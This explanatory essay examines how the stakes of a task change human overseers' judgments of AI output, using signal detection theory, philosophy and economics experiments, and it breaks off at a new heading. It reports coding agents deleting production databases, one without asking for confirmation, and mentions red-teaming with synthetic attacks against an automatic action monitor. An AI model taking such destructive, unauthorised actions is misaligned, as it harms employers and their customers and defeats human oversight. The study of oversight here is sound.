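# How the stakes of a task change human overseers' judgments

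## What is at stake when a person oversees an AI system?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system produces or does and steps in when something is wrong. A software developer does this many times a day when working with an AI agent, a program that runs commands and changes files to carry out a task. Suppose the agent asks permission to delete some files. Carelessly approving the request would waste ten minutes of the developer's time if the files belong to a practice project, but it could destroy the employer's customer records if they belong to its live database. The request may be worded identically in both cases, but the same developer may not read it the same way.

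*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its coding agent, includes a harm scale that illustrates how widely the stakes can vary. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live production database that customers depend on scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

A good deal of AI oversight depends on the assumption that people notice when the stakes are higher and act on it. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The firm's cloud host, Railway, then added safeguards, and its notice of them in *Changelog #0288* (2026) includes the sentence "A human hesitates before a bad command." On Railway's blog, Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that humans know "production" is different from "staging",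 the test version where developers try out changes. The assumption about human behaviour may well be right, but the incident is no evidence either way, because the agent asked nobody for confirmation, as Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*.

### The jobs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law require it. The definition covers both fast work, such as supervising autonomous vehicles, and slow work, such as medical or judicial decisions. Two of the jobs below, comparing answers and red-teaming, are borderline cases because they often take place before a system reaches the public. They are included because, as in the other jobs,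 an overseer judges what an AI system does and others then build on that judgment. An overseer here means a person who can accept, correct or stop what the system does.

**Comparing two answers.** Companies that train chatbots pay people to say which of two answers is better. In the procedure that *Llama 2* (2023) describes for a family of language models, an annotator writes a prompt, receives responses from two variants of the model and picks one according to set criteria for helpfulness or safety. Developers use these choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. The reward model can score far more answers than any workforce could read, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen answer need not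 be correct, only better than the alternative. Raters can often mark how strongly they prefer it, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the mark to A or B before training, so the data may not show whether a rater found the rejected answer slightly clumsy or dangerous.

When a person checks AI advice, the system recommends and the person decides. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. It highlights suspect regions and gives a probability, and a radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the image and makes the decision. The doctor can err by accepting incorrect advice or by rejecting correct advice, which Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call over-reliance and under-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance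 more broadly, to include handing the system a decision that the person should have kept.

**Approving an agent's actions.** A coding agent may ask a person for permission before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as the original default for the company's own agent. In August 2026, Anthropic switched new sessions on several of its plans to an automatic check, though users can still choose to approve actions themselves. Developers who do so see a line of text and answer yes or no, often in the middle of other work, and after many requests people stop paying close attention. One way to reduce the number of requests is to use a sandbox, a closed environment that isolates the agent's tools so that its actions have no effect outside. Sandboxes are also used to test agents and the people who supervise them.

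A safety driver sits in a self-driving car under test, watches the road and the car's behaviour, and takes over when the software fails. The driver may go hours without having to intervene, but when a failure comes, there may be only a second or two to respond, so the driver must already know what is happening around the car. Among the oversight jobs, this one allows the least time to think and carries the most direct physical danger.

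**Red-teaming.** A red-teamer tries, with permission, to make a system fail or cause harm so that its makers can fix the weakness before an attacker finds it. For example, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work to see which got past an automatic check. A successful data theft inside a sandbox harms no one, but someone must still decide whether the system's actions would have been harmful outside the test. The red-teamer therefore has to think like an overseer as well as an attacker.

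### Four things called "stakes"

Stakes are what follows, for the overseer or for other people, from judging rightly or wrongly. The word covers at least four separate things.

One aspect of the stakes is whether the consequences are real, hypothetical or simulated. A person only imagines hypothetical consequences, as when answering a questionnaire item such as "Would you approve this command?" Simulated consequences occur in an artificial setting and harm nobody, as when an agent in a sandbox deletes a dummy database. The line between real and unreal consequences is not always clear. A rater's choice between two answers has no immediate effect, but it helps train a model that other people will use.

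The size of the stakes depends on whether someone can undo the damage. Until the PocketOS incident, a customer who deleted a storage volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. An overseer who knew only the website's 48-hour window would have underestimated the stakes of approving a deletion through the programming interface. Railway now allows 48 hours for both, which considerably lowers the stakes of a mistaken approval without any change in the overseer.

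The stakes also differ in who bears the consequences. When the PocketOS database disappeared, some car-rental firms could not find the records of people arriving to pick up their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Those customers had no say in what the agent did. An overseer usually has something at stake too, whether wages, reputation or, in a test car, their life. The overseer's interests can conflict with those of the people affected. If a manager complains about every delay, the reviewer bears the consequences of each false alarm (an intervention where nothing was wrong), while customers bear those of each miss (a fault that the reviewer let through).

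Finally, an overseer may or may not believe in the consequences, and that belief can be wrong. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, described an evening in February 2026 when he was using an AI agent with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and records what exists in a file. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began to build everything a second time. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over his old files. He did not notice that the agent had unpacked them and replaced the new record with the old one, which listed a live teaching platform. When the agent said it would destroy the resources through Terraform because this was cleaner, the reasoning seemed logical to him and he let it run. The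 command deleted two and a half years of course data, which Amazon's support staff recovered a day later.

Grigorev fairly blames himself for relying too much on the agent. Still, he had hesitated once that evening, over the list of resources, and he knew that a live platform differs from a set of duplicates. He did not know which of the two the command would reach. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake that caused the automation to mix up what was "real" and what was safe to delete. Grigorev, who was watching, mixed them up too. One case cannot show how common this is, but it does show that Railway's sentence needs a condition: a human may hesitate before a command that they believe is bad. The opposite error is also possible, as when people in an unannounced fire drill think the fire is real.

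The table places the jobs on the four dimensions. The entries describe typical cases, and several of them would change with the setting.

| Job | Are the consequences real? | How large are they? | Who bears them? | Does the overseer believe in them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | Yes, but late and indirect, through training | Tiny for one choice, possibly large for many thousands | Later users of the model; the rater risks little beyond pay | Weakly, since the rater never meets those users |
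| Checking AI advice | Yes in a clinic; no in a study with invented cases | Up to a life | Mainly the patient; also the doctor's standing | Usually, in a clinic |
| Approving an agent's actions | Yes in a live system; simulated in a sandbox | From a scratch file to a company's data | Employer and customers; the developer in part | Often, but the developer may mistake which system the agent is touching |
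| Watching a self-driving car | Yes on a public road | Injury or death | Other road users and the safety driver | Yes if asked, though perhaps less vividly after many quiet hours |
| Red-teaming in a sandbox | Simulated | None during the test; large later if a weakness stays hidden | Nobody during the test; later the system's users | No, the red-teamer knows it is a test |

Studies that "raise the stakes" generally change only one or two of the things at stake. Paying participants a bonus for correct answers gives them something to lose, but their answers don't affect any patient's health.

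### What stakes could change in a judgment

With more at stake, an overseer may put in more effort, such as reading the whole command, opening the file or looking at the scan again. This can improve sensitivity, which is how well the overseer tells bad outputs from good ones, but effort has limits. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work to list what an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own state (a tired or drunk overseer lacks it) and the motivation to do the job properly. Higher stakes plausibly add motivation, which long and monotonous monitoring wears away. They do not supply knowledge, even to someone who cares as much as Grigorev did about his database.

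The overseer's threshold, meaning how strong the evidence of a fault must be before they intervene, may also move. On Tuesday the developer might refuse every request that contains the word "delete" without examining any of them more closely than on Monday. That produces fewer misses and more false alarms. An employer who counts only the disasters avoided would mistake this for greater care, although the developer is no better at telling a bad command from a good one. How far the threshold should move depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

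A change in values is harder to see, and it matters most when raters compare answers. If a user asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a medicine, a rater with forty more comparisons to do may prefer the answer that is clear and friendly. If the question came from their own mother, the same rater might want the answer that sends her to a doctor, or might find that answer evasive and want the plain facts. None of these choices is necessarily a mistake. The rater weighs the same two texts differently each time, so paying more attention would not make the verdicts agree. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters who are told to apply a given set of preferences follow those instructions or their own values.

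High stakes can also make people worse at the task, lowering their sensitivity even as they try harder. A safety driver who suddenly sees a pedestrian may freeze or steer the wrong way. A doctor afraid of missing a bleed may stare at the region the software has highlighted and overlook the rest of the image.

These effects can occur together and mask one another. An overseer's score may stay the same because extra effort offsets the harm done by pressure. An overseer may also catch more faults either by reading more closely or by rejecting more outputs in general, and only the number of false alarms helps to tell which.

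### Evidence from one level of stakes, used at another

This matters in practice because researchers often study oversight away from the settings where it takes place. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of human-AI decision-making in which crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, acted as the decision-makers. One of the studies paid each participant a flat $2.50. Kaur and colleagues warn that in such a setting the money can become the main motive, rather than the perceived stakes of the decision. Of the 22 studies of reliance that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used novices and 7 simulated the AI system. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors will catch a tool's errors will find plenty of evidence of this sort, and has to decide how much weight to give it.

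Preference data is also collected in one setting and used in another. Professional workers produce much of it as part of their jobs, and the resulting models then answer people who may act on what they read. Lambert asks whether preferences collected in a professional setting carry over to those people at all. Red-teamers' findings in a sandbox likewise inform judgments about whether a system is safe to release. When Anthropic made automatic checks of agents' actions the default for many of its users, it also relied partly on evidence from paid testers in a test environment where no dangerous command could run. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

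Tests in which mistakes have no real consequences could make human oversight look either weaker or stronger than it is at work. If participants are careless because nothing can go wrong, they will do worse than they would on the job, and a company may replace its reviewers with software because of an unfair comparison. But participants also know that someone is observing them, the session is short, and faults usually turn up far more often than in a normal week. All of that could make them more alert than they would be on the job, and the company would then keep its reviewers and rely on them to catch errors they will miss.

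## How should higher stakes change an overseer's judgment?

Signal detection theory can describe how an overseer should respond to higher stakes more exactly than "be more careful", which could mean making more effort or just lowering the threshold for flagging an output. Psychologists have long used the theory to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs from AI systems. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well an overseer can tell bad outputs from good ones, from the threshold, which is how much evidence the overseer needs before flagging one. Once someone has specified how bad each kind of error is, the theory also gives the best threshold.

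### When to intervene

Take again the developer whose agent asks permission to run a command. After reading the request, the developer thinks there is some probability q that the command is faulty. Refusing a sound command costs C_FA, the price of a false alarm. Approving a faulty one costs C_M, the price of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. Refusing does harm only if the command was sound, so its expected cost is (1 − q) × C_FA. Approving does harm only if the command was faulty, so its expected cost is q × C_M. Refusing is therefore the cheaper choice when

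q × C_M > (1 − q) × C_FA,

which rearranges to

q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

If missing a fault is as bad as raising a false alarm, the developer should refuse whenever a fault is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the developer should refuse even when the chance of a fault is only 1%.

The probability q combines how common faults are in general with how suspicious this particular request looks, and it helps to pull the two apart. Let p be the base rate, the share of all commands that are faulty. The likelihood ratio then measures the evidence in the request itself: how many times more often a request that looks like this turns up among faulty commands than among sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a fault after reading, q/(1 − q), equal the odds beforehand, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The developer should intervene when

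likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × C_FA/C_M.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes a test of how well people work with AI, gives a fuller version of this rule that also assigns a value to correct decisions. The simpler version is enough here. An overseer should need less evidence to intervene when missing a fault would do more harm, and more evidence when faults are rarer.

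### The same overseer at $500 and at $5

Suppose each command leaves the developer with an impression of how suspicious it is. Sound commands vary around some average, and faulty ones vary equally widely around a higher average. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If d' is 1.5, a developer who refuses every command that seems more suspicious than the midpoint between the averages catches 77% of the faulty commands but also refuses 23% of the sound ones.

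Suppose 1 command in 100 is faulty and a false alarm costs $5 in lost time. A miss costs $500 in the live system but might cost $5 in a test, where the only damage is to a dummy file and some embarrassment. The table shows the developer's best possible results over 10,000 commands, 100 of them faulty.

| | Live system: a miss costs $500 | Test: a miss costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse when the probability of a fault exceeds | 0.99% | 50% |
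| Likelihood ratio needed | 0.99 | 99 |
| Faults caught, out of 100 | 78 | 1 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 sound commands | About 2,260 (23%) | About 1 |
| Total cost of errors | About $22,500 | About $498 |
| Cost of approving everything unread | $50,000 | $500 |

The developer's ability to tell faulty commands from sound ones is the same in both columns. In the test, the best policy lets through 99 of every 100 faulty commands, because refusing a command makes sense only when it is more likely faulty than sound, and at this base rate very few commands look that bad. The developer's ability saves less than $2 over 10,000 commands there. An observer who saw only the catch rate would conclude that people are hopeless at this job. In the live system, about 29 of every 30 refusals stop a sound command, so the developer might seem obstructive to someone who saw only the refusals.

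A catch rate therefore measures ability only when it is paired with the false-alarm rate. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that, in the extreme case where false alarms are unlimited and carry no penalty, rejecting everything detects every error. An analyst who has both rates can convert each to its position on the normal curve and subtract the second from the first, which gives a d' of 1.5 in either column. In practice, this calculation may fail when stakes are low. A test session of 200 commands would contain about two faults, and this developer would most likely catch neither and raise no false alarms. The record would then contain only approvals, and the analyst could not estimate d' from it.

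Test designers usually make faults far more common than they are at work, which lowers the threshold for flagging a command and so counteracts the missing stakes. If half the commands in the $5 test were faulty, the best threshold would be a likelihood ratio of 1, and the developer would catch 77% of faults with 23% false alarms. These figures would almost match the live ones, but only because the extra faults happened to offset the missing stakes. If the designer also paid a bonus for each catch, the threshold could easily fall below its live level.

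*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. By that definition, the developer who approves nearly everything in the test is not over-relying on the agent. The developer would be over-relying if they kept the same threshold in the live system, where it would cost about $49,500, only slightly less than approving everything unread.

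People do carry thresholds over, at least in part. They move their threshold less than changes in base rates and payoffs require, which psychologists call "sluggish beta". *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) cites examples from laboratory tasks, visual inspection and reading dental images. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, likewise report that people do not easily adapt to payoffs, and suggest that differences in appetite for risk may partly explain this. If the developer moved only halfway from the test threshold to the live one (measured on a logarithmic scale), they would still be far too lenient. The catch rate would rise from 1% to 22%, and errors in the live system would cost about $39,600 instead of $22,500.

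Instead of minimising average loss, a developer could defensibly use the minimax rule, which makes the worst expected loss as small as possible. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed it for cases where nobody knows the base rate. On the live system, a developer following this rule would catch 99% of faults but refuse about 82% of sound commands. At the stated base rate, the average loss would be nearly twice that of the threshold that minimises it. Someone who doubted that faults were as rare as 1 in 100, or who could not survive a single bad miss, might still prefer the minimax rule.

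### How hard to look

So far the developer has had a fixed impression of each command and only had to decide what to do about it. But the developer can also open the script that the command runs, and that takes time. Looking is worthwhile when

p × C_M × (gain in detection) > cost of inspecting.

Say that opening the script would raise the catch rate by ten percentage points, with no more false alarms. In the live system that is worth 0.01 × $500 × 0.10, or 50 cents a command. For someone whose time costs $60 an hour, this pays for half a minute of reading. In the test it is worth half a cent, which pays for about a third of a second. (The rule leaves out a further benefit, that a closer look clears some sound commands that the developer would otherwise have refused.)

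In real oversight, mistakes build on one another, which complicates the calculation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose later actions rest on earlier ones that nobody reviewed. If mistakes didn't build up this way, the best policy would be to review every action when the expected harm of one unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise to review none. Because they do, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the expected harm of each is less than the cost of a review. In one of the book's examples, the expected harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions.

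The best amount of checking depends on whose losses are counted. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and check the result. The worker chooses the checking effort that maximises a "verification surplus": the chance that the AI is wrong, times the worker's gain from correcting the error, times the chance of spotting it, minus the effort of checking. In the paper's illustration, the worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12 but bears only 30% of the worker's effort. A perfectly rational worker will then check less than the institution would like. Small differences in checking skill can also tip a worker from verifying the AI's output to sending it on without checking it. Neither result requires laziness or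 misplaced trust, so an employer who wants more checking may get further by changing what the reviewer stands to lose, or by making checks quicker, than by urging vigilance.

Users of AI describe something like this rule. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their checking to the perceived stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One became "more mindless" when rushing, which sounds like a choice about effort, though perhaps a bad one. Another had drifted into checking less and noticed only when the AI cited an article that did not exist. That drift does not sound like a choice, and an inspection rule cannot help a person who has stopped asking whether to inspect.

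In the economic theory of rational inattention, people decide how much to find out by weighing the value of a better decision against the effort of reaching it. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested this with students who looked at a screen of 100 red and blue balls. In the experiment that varied the reward, the screen held either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability, and the student had to say which. There was no time limit, and students could not leave early by finishing early, so a student who wanted to be right could count the balls. A correct answer earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40, and each of the 52 students answered 50 questions at each level.

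Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. Because the two states were equally likely and paid the same, the gain must have come from better discrimination (d' rose from roughly 0.9 to 1.4) rather than a shift in threshold. The choices of 81% of the students did not conflict significantly with the general form of the theory. But the students responded less to rising rewards than the version economists most often use would predict, and they varied greatly. Some guessed at every reward level, some were nearly always right even for the smallest reward, and others worked harder as the reward grew.

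The stakes were tiny throughout, because only one of the 200 questions in a session counted for payment. A correct answer was therefore worth about 1 cent on average at the lowest payment level and 19 cents at the highest. The experiment shows that attention responds to incentives, but it can't show how much harder a person would look if a company's records were at risk.

A separate experiment by Dean and Neligh, with 28 students, rules out the explanation that higher stakes change only what people choose and not how well they see. The students first chose between a safe option and a second option that paid slightly more in one state and less in the other, so they had little reason to look closely. The researchers then added a third option that paid 100 points in one state and nothing in the other. This gave the students a reason to find out which state held, and many who did so found that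 it favoured the second option. In that state, the second option's share of choices rose from 28% to 56%. If the students had seen equally well throughout, adding a third option could not have raised that share.

This is a second reason to distrust low-stakes results in AI oversight. Reporting false alarms alongside catches corrects for a shifted threshold, but not for overseers making less effort because they saw no reason to make more. Even a carefully measured d' from a harmless setting, such as the one Anthropic's paid testers worked in, may therefore underestimate what people can notice.

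### Should the person who weighs the evidence also weigh the cost?

The formula for the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error would be, and someone has to decide that. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether it should be the person who judges the evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it has to be. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should want far more assurance that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. This later became known as the argument from inductive risk. *Inductive Risk* quotes Heather Douglas's modern version from 2009, in which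 she argues that scientists should weigh the possible social and ethical consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly".

Richard Jeffrey accepted the reasoning but used it to reject its first premise, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he asked what a laboratory should conclude about a batch of polio vaccine that is probably, but not certainly, free of live virus. The evidence might justify giving the vaccine to a pet monkey but not to a child. Accepting the hypothesis that the batch is safe would therefore mislead the doctor, while rejecting it would mislead the vet. The strictest possible standard would be wrong for every less serious use. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should state a probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

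Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that announcing a probability of 0.98 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.98, which again raises the question of how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that it is not scientists' job to accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that his view had weaknesses that might prove fatal, among them that no textbook attaches a probability to Maxwell's equations. Rudner's reply seems stronger when applied to effort, because a laboratory must decide how many samples to test before it reports any number, and a sensible laboratory tests more when children will receive the vaccine. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but defends his conclusion on other grounds for scientists who advise policy makers.

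Both sides are partly right about AI oversight, and which one applies depends on the overseer's job. A developer who must answer yes or no to a command, or a safety driver with a second to brake, cannot just report a probability. Jeffrey remarked that a skater who trusts thin ice cannot arrange to fall in only part way. These overseers set a threshold whether or not they think about the consequences of a mistake, so they need to know what those consequences are. A rater who compares two answers does not know whether the reader will be idly curious or about to stop taking a medicine, much as Jeffrey's laboratory does not know how its vaccine will be used. It makes sense for the rater to record how likely and how serious a fault seems, and to leave the cut-off to someone who knows the use. Developers who reduce a graded preference to A or B discard some of the information this requires.

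### Does knowledge itself depend on the stakes?

Some philosophers go further than Rudner and hold that the stakes affect what a person knows, as well as what they should do. Suppose a woman remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, and plans to pay in a cheque this Saturday. If little depends on the cheque, most people would say she knows the bank will be open. If she will lose her house if the money arrives late, it may seem that she doesn't know and should check. Jason Stanley, and Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, have defended versions of this view. *What's A(t) Stake?* (2024) states the view's central claim that when two people have equally good grounds for the same belief, one may fail to know it because she has more at stake, while the other knows it.

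The argument starts from the premise that if you know something, you may rely on it in deciding what to do. The woman with the house at risk may not rely on her memory without checking, so she does not know. Opponents deny the premise. They say that she knows in both cases, and that a person who knows something may still be foolish to skip an easy check when an error would ruin her. A third camp, the contextualists, holds that the word "know" sets a higher standard in conversations where more is at stake.

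All of them appeal to what ordinary speakers would say, which researchers can test. Rose, Machery, Stich and their colleagues (2019) gave high-stakes and low-stakes versions of the bank story to 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries, and concluded that the stakes don't affect whether people ascribe knowledge. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, which covered 17 populations in 11 countries, found that the effect of stakes depends on how the question is worded. There was no sign that the stakes mattered when the story fixed the evidence and participants were asked whether the character knew. But the stakes did matter, across cultures, when participants were asked how much evidence the character would need in order to know. *The stakes effect* reports medium to large effects in two experiments with a newer method, which tests whether people would take back a claim to knowledge once the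 stakes have risen.

A developer who "knows" that a command is safe should still open the script if the expected benefit of checking outweighs the effort. Philosophers can accept this benchmark for overseers whether or not they think she really knows. The experiments suggest that an overseer's answer may depend on how the question is worded. Stakes made no difference with wording similar to "Is this command safe?", but they did with wording similar to "How much would you check before running it?" Applying this result to overseers is conjecture, because the participants were judging characters in a story and had nothing to lose themselves.

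## Do people choose differently when money or harm is only hypothetical?

In the worked example above, the developer's best policy was to refuse far more commands when a miss cost $500 than when it cost $5. People might or might not follow that policy if the $500 existed only in an experimenter's instructions. Economists have studied this question longest, usually by asking some people what they would pay or choose and having others make the same decision with real consequences. They call the difference between the two groups' choices hypothetical bias.

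Researchers define hypothetical bias in different ways. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) collects definitions from the literature, and some of them specify a direction. Kang and Camerer (2013), for example, describe a common finding that people value goods more highly when the money is hypothetical. Other definitions cover a difference in either direction between hypothetical and real choices. The broader definition suits oversight better, because people overstate some of the things they would do and understate others.

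### Saying what one would pay

The economists Wallis and Friedman criticised hypothetical answers in 1942, and by the end of the 1950s most experimental economists paid participants according to their choices. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) summarises the evidence since then. In 1999, Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 36 studies that compared hypothetical with real stakes, and in 26 of them (72%) the stakes shifted the typical value of at least one outcome. That count probably overstates the effect of real stakes a little, since a study that measures six outcomes has six chances to find a shift. In 2008, Harrison and Rutström reviewed 35 studies of willingness to pay, of which only 16 reported a statistically significant gap between hypothetical and real stakes. Only two reported no gap at all, but chance alone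 will nearly always produce some difference between two groups.

The gap is especially large when researchers ask people what they would pay for public goods such as environmental protection. In meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, estimates of the overstatement range from 35% to 200%, too wide a range to use as a correction factor. Someone who would actually pay $10 to protect a wetland might say $13.50 or $30.

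Overseers also make promises that require nothing of them at the time. A reviewer who tells a researcher "I would always read the script first" is offering to spend time, much as the survey respondent offers to spend money. It seems reasonable to discount the reviewer's promise too, but we don't know by how much, because nobody in these studies was judging whether something was faulty.

### Lotteries with real and imaginary prizes

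Paying for a wetland reflects generosity as much as judgment. Lottery experiments come closer to the overseer's problem, which is how much risk to accept. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave students and some business-school staff a list of ten choices between two lotteries. Option A was fairly safe, paying either $2.00 or $1.60, while Option B paid either $3.85 or $0.10. Both lotteries had a 10% chance of paying their higher prize in the first choice, and that chance rose by 10 percentage points with each choice, reaching 100% in the tenth.

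Most people start by choosing A, the safer option, and switch to B somewhere down the list. Someone who cares only about the average payoff switches after four safe choices, because A is worth more on average in the fourth choice ($1.76 against $1.60) but less in the fifth ($1.80 against about $1.98). Anyone who stays with A beyond that point is giving up expected money to avoid the risk of ending up with ten cents, so the number of safe choices is a simple measure of risk aversion.

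After a participant finished the list, the experimenters picked one of the ten choices at random and played it for cash. They then offered the same list with every prize multiplied by 20, 50 or 90. Some participants made these choices hypothetically, some for real money, and some did both in turn. At 90 times the original scale, the safe option paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. The table shows the average number of safe choices and results from a second experiment in 2005.

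| Prizes | Real money | Hypothetical money |
|---|---|---|
| 2002, original scale | 5.2 | not tested |
| 2002, 20 times | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 2002, 50 times | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 2002, 90 times | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| 2005, original scale | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 2005, 20 times | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Participants became steadily more cautious as the prizes grew when the money was real, but when it was hypothetical they chose at every scale much as they did when playing for a few real dollars. Of the 93 people who faced both versions at 20 times the original scale, 44 were more cautious with real money and 7 were less cautious. At 90 times the original scale, with real money, the risky option paid either $346.50 or $9, and 6 of the 18 participants took it only when the $346.50 was certain.

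Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, pointed out a flaw in the 2002 design. Participants always played for small prizes before large ones, so practice could have made them cautious. Their own data suggested that it did, somewhat. Participants made 5.3 safe choices at the original scale. At ten times that scale, they made 6.4 if they had already played the smaller list and 6.0 if they had not.

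Holt and Laury answered this objection in a second paper, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2005), with an experiment in which most participants saw only one list. Multiplying real prizes by 20 still added one safe choice, a statistically significant increase, while multiplying hypothetical prizes by 20 added a tenth of one, which was not significant. The samples were small (48 people in each real-money group and 36 in each hypothetical group), but the earlier pattern held.

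The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had defended hypothetical questions on the assumption that people often know how they would act in a real situation. Holt and Laury conclude that their participants did not know, and that people typically underestimate how much they will avoid risk once large sums are real. Rewriting the instructions of an oversight test may therefore do little to raise its stakes. Telling a tester to imagine that the database is worth a million dollars multiplies a hypothetical payoff, which had almost no effect on people's choices in these experiments. The parallel is loose, because participants were shown the odds and could not lose their own money, while an overseer has to estimate the odds and is usually trying to prevent a loss.

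People can also become more cautious without reasoning better. In *How Real Is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) raised the stakes in the Allais paradox, a pair of lottery choices in which many people contradict the standard theory of rational choice. Participants departed from the theory more often at higher stakes. Real consequences may push an overseer further towards a choice that feels safe, whether or not it is right.

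### Experiments that found no difference

Many recent experiments find that hypothetical and real stakes produce the same average answers. In *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020), some participants chose between earlier and later payments that they would really receive, and others made the same choices hypothetically. The researchers estimated how heavily each person discounted the future and how much extra weight they gave to immediate money. Hypothetical payment made no significant difference to either estimate. Fitzgerald cites a meta-analysis of discount rates with the same result, and a 2021 study by Brañas-Garza and colleagues that used a Holt and Laury list and found practically equal numbers of safe choices under real and hypothetical payment. The 2021 study used a test designed to show that two averages are close, so its result is stronger evidence than a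 failure to find a difference. It does not contradict Holt and Laury, whose participants made 5.7 and 5.6 safe choices in the two conditions when the prizes were a few dollars.

Generosity, too, sometimes changes little when the money is real. Psychologists at Stony Brook University asked 40 students to bring the names and addresses of people at various social distances, from their closest friend or relative to the twentieth person on their list. Each student then chose repeatedly between some money for themselves and $30 for one of those people. In the real version, the experimenter picked one choice at random and posted a money order to whoever was due to receive it. The researchers' fitted curves imply that a typical student would give up about $20 for the tenth person on the list when the choices were hypothetical, and about $18 when they were real. The difference was not statistically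 significant, but with 20 students in each group, only a very large difference would have been.

However, *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2025), which had a much larger sample, found no significant difference in how much people gave away whether all, some or none of the decisions were paid. It used a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide a sum with an anonymous stranger, who has no say. The researchers recruited 1,195 people online to divide £1 and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions: everyone's decision was paid, one in ten was paid, or none was. More than 60% of participants gave away exactly half, and about 10% kept everything.

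The researchers then ran the game with £5 and another 308 people. Those who knew they would be paid were more selfish than their counterparts in the £1 game, while the one-in-ten and hypothetical groups gave about as much as their counterparts had. The most plausible explanation, which Brañas-Garza and colleagues favour, is that £1 was too small for people to treat as real stakes. If so, several of the experiments that found no difference may have compared hypothetical stakes with stakes that people did not treat as real. The comparison between £1 and £5 is weaker than the comparisons within each game, because the researchers recruited the two groups of participants separately. Still, as in the lotteries, a bigger prize changed people's choices only when they were sure to be paid.

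Most online studies of human oversight pay similarly small sums. If participants who are offered a few pence for each AI error they catch do no better than unpaid participants, this may show only that such small payments make no difference, and larger stakes might still affect performance.

Economists also expected real stakes to make answers less erratic, because people should take more care when they have something to gain. A 1993 review by Smith and Walker supported this, finding that in nearly all of 31 studies, results were closer to the theory's predictions when the stakes were real. In the dictator games, however, the hypothetical answers were less scattered, because more of them clustered around an equal split. When participants in an oversight test all give similar answers, they may be taking the test seriously, or they may all be choosing an answer that looks respectable and has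 no consequences for them.

### Equal averages can hide unequal effects

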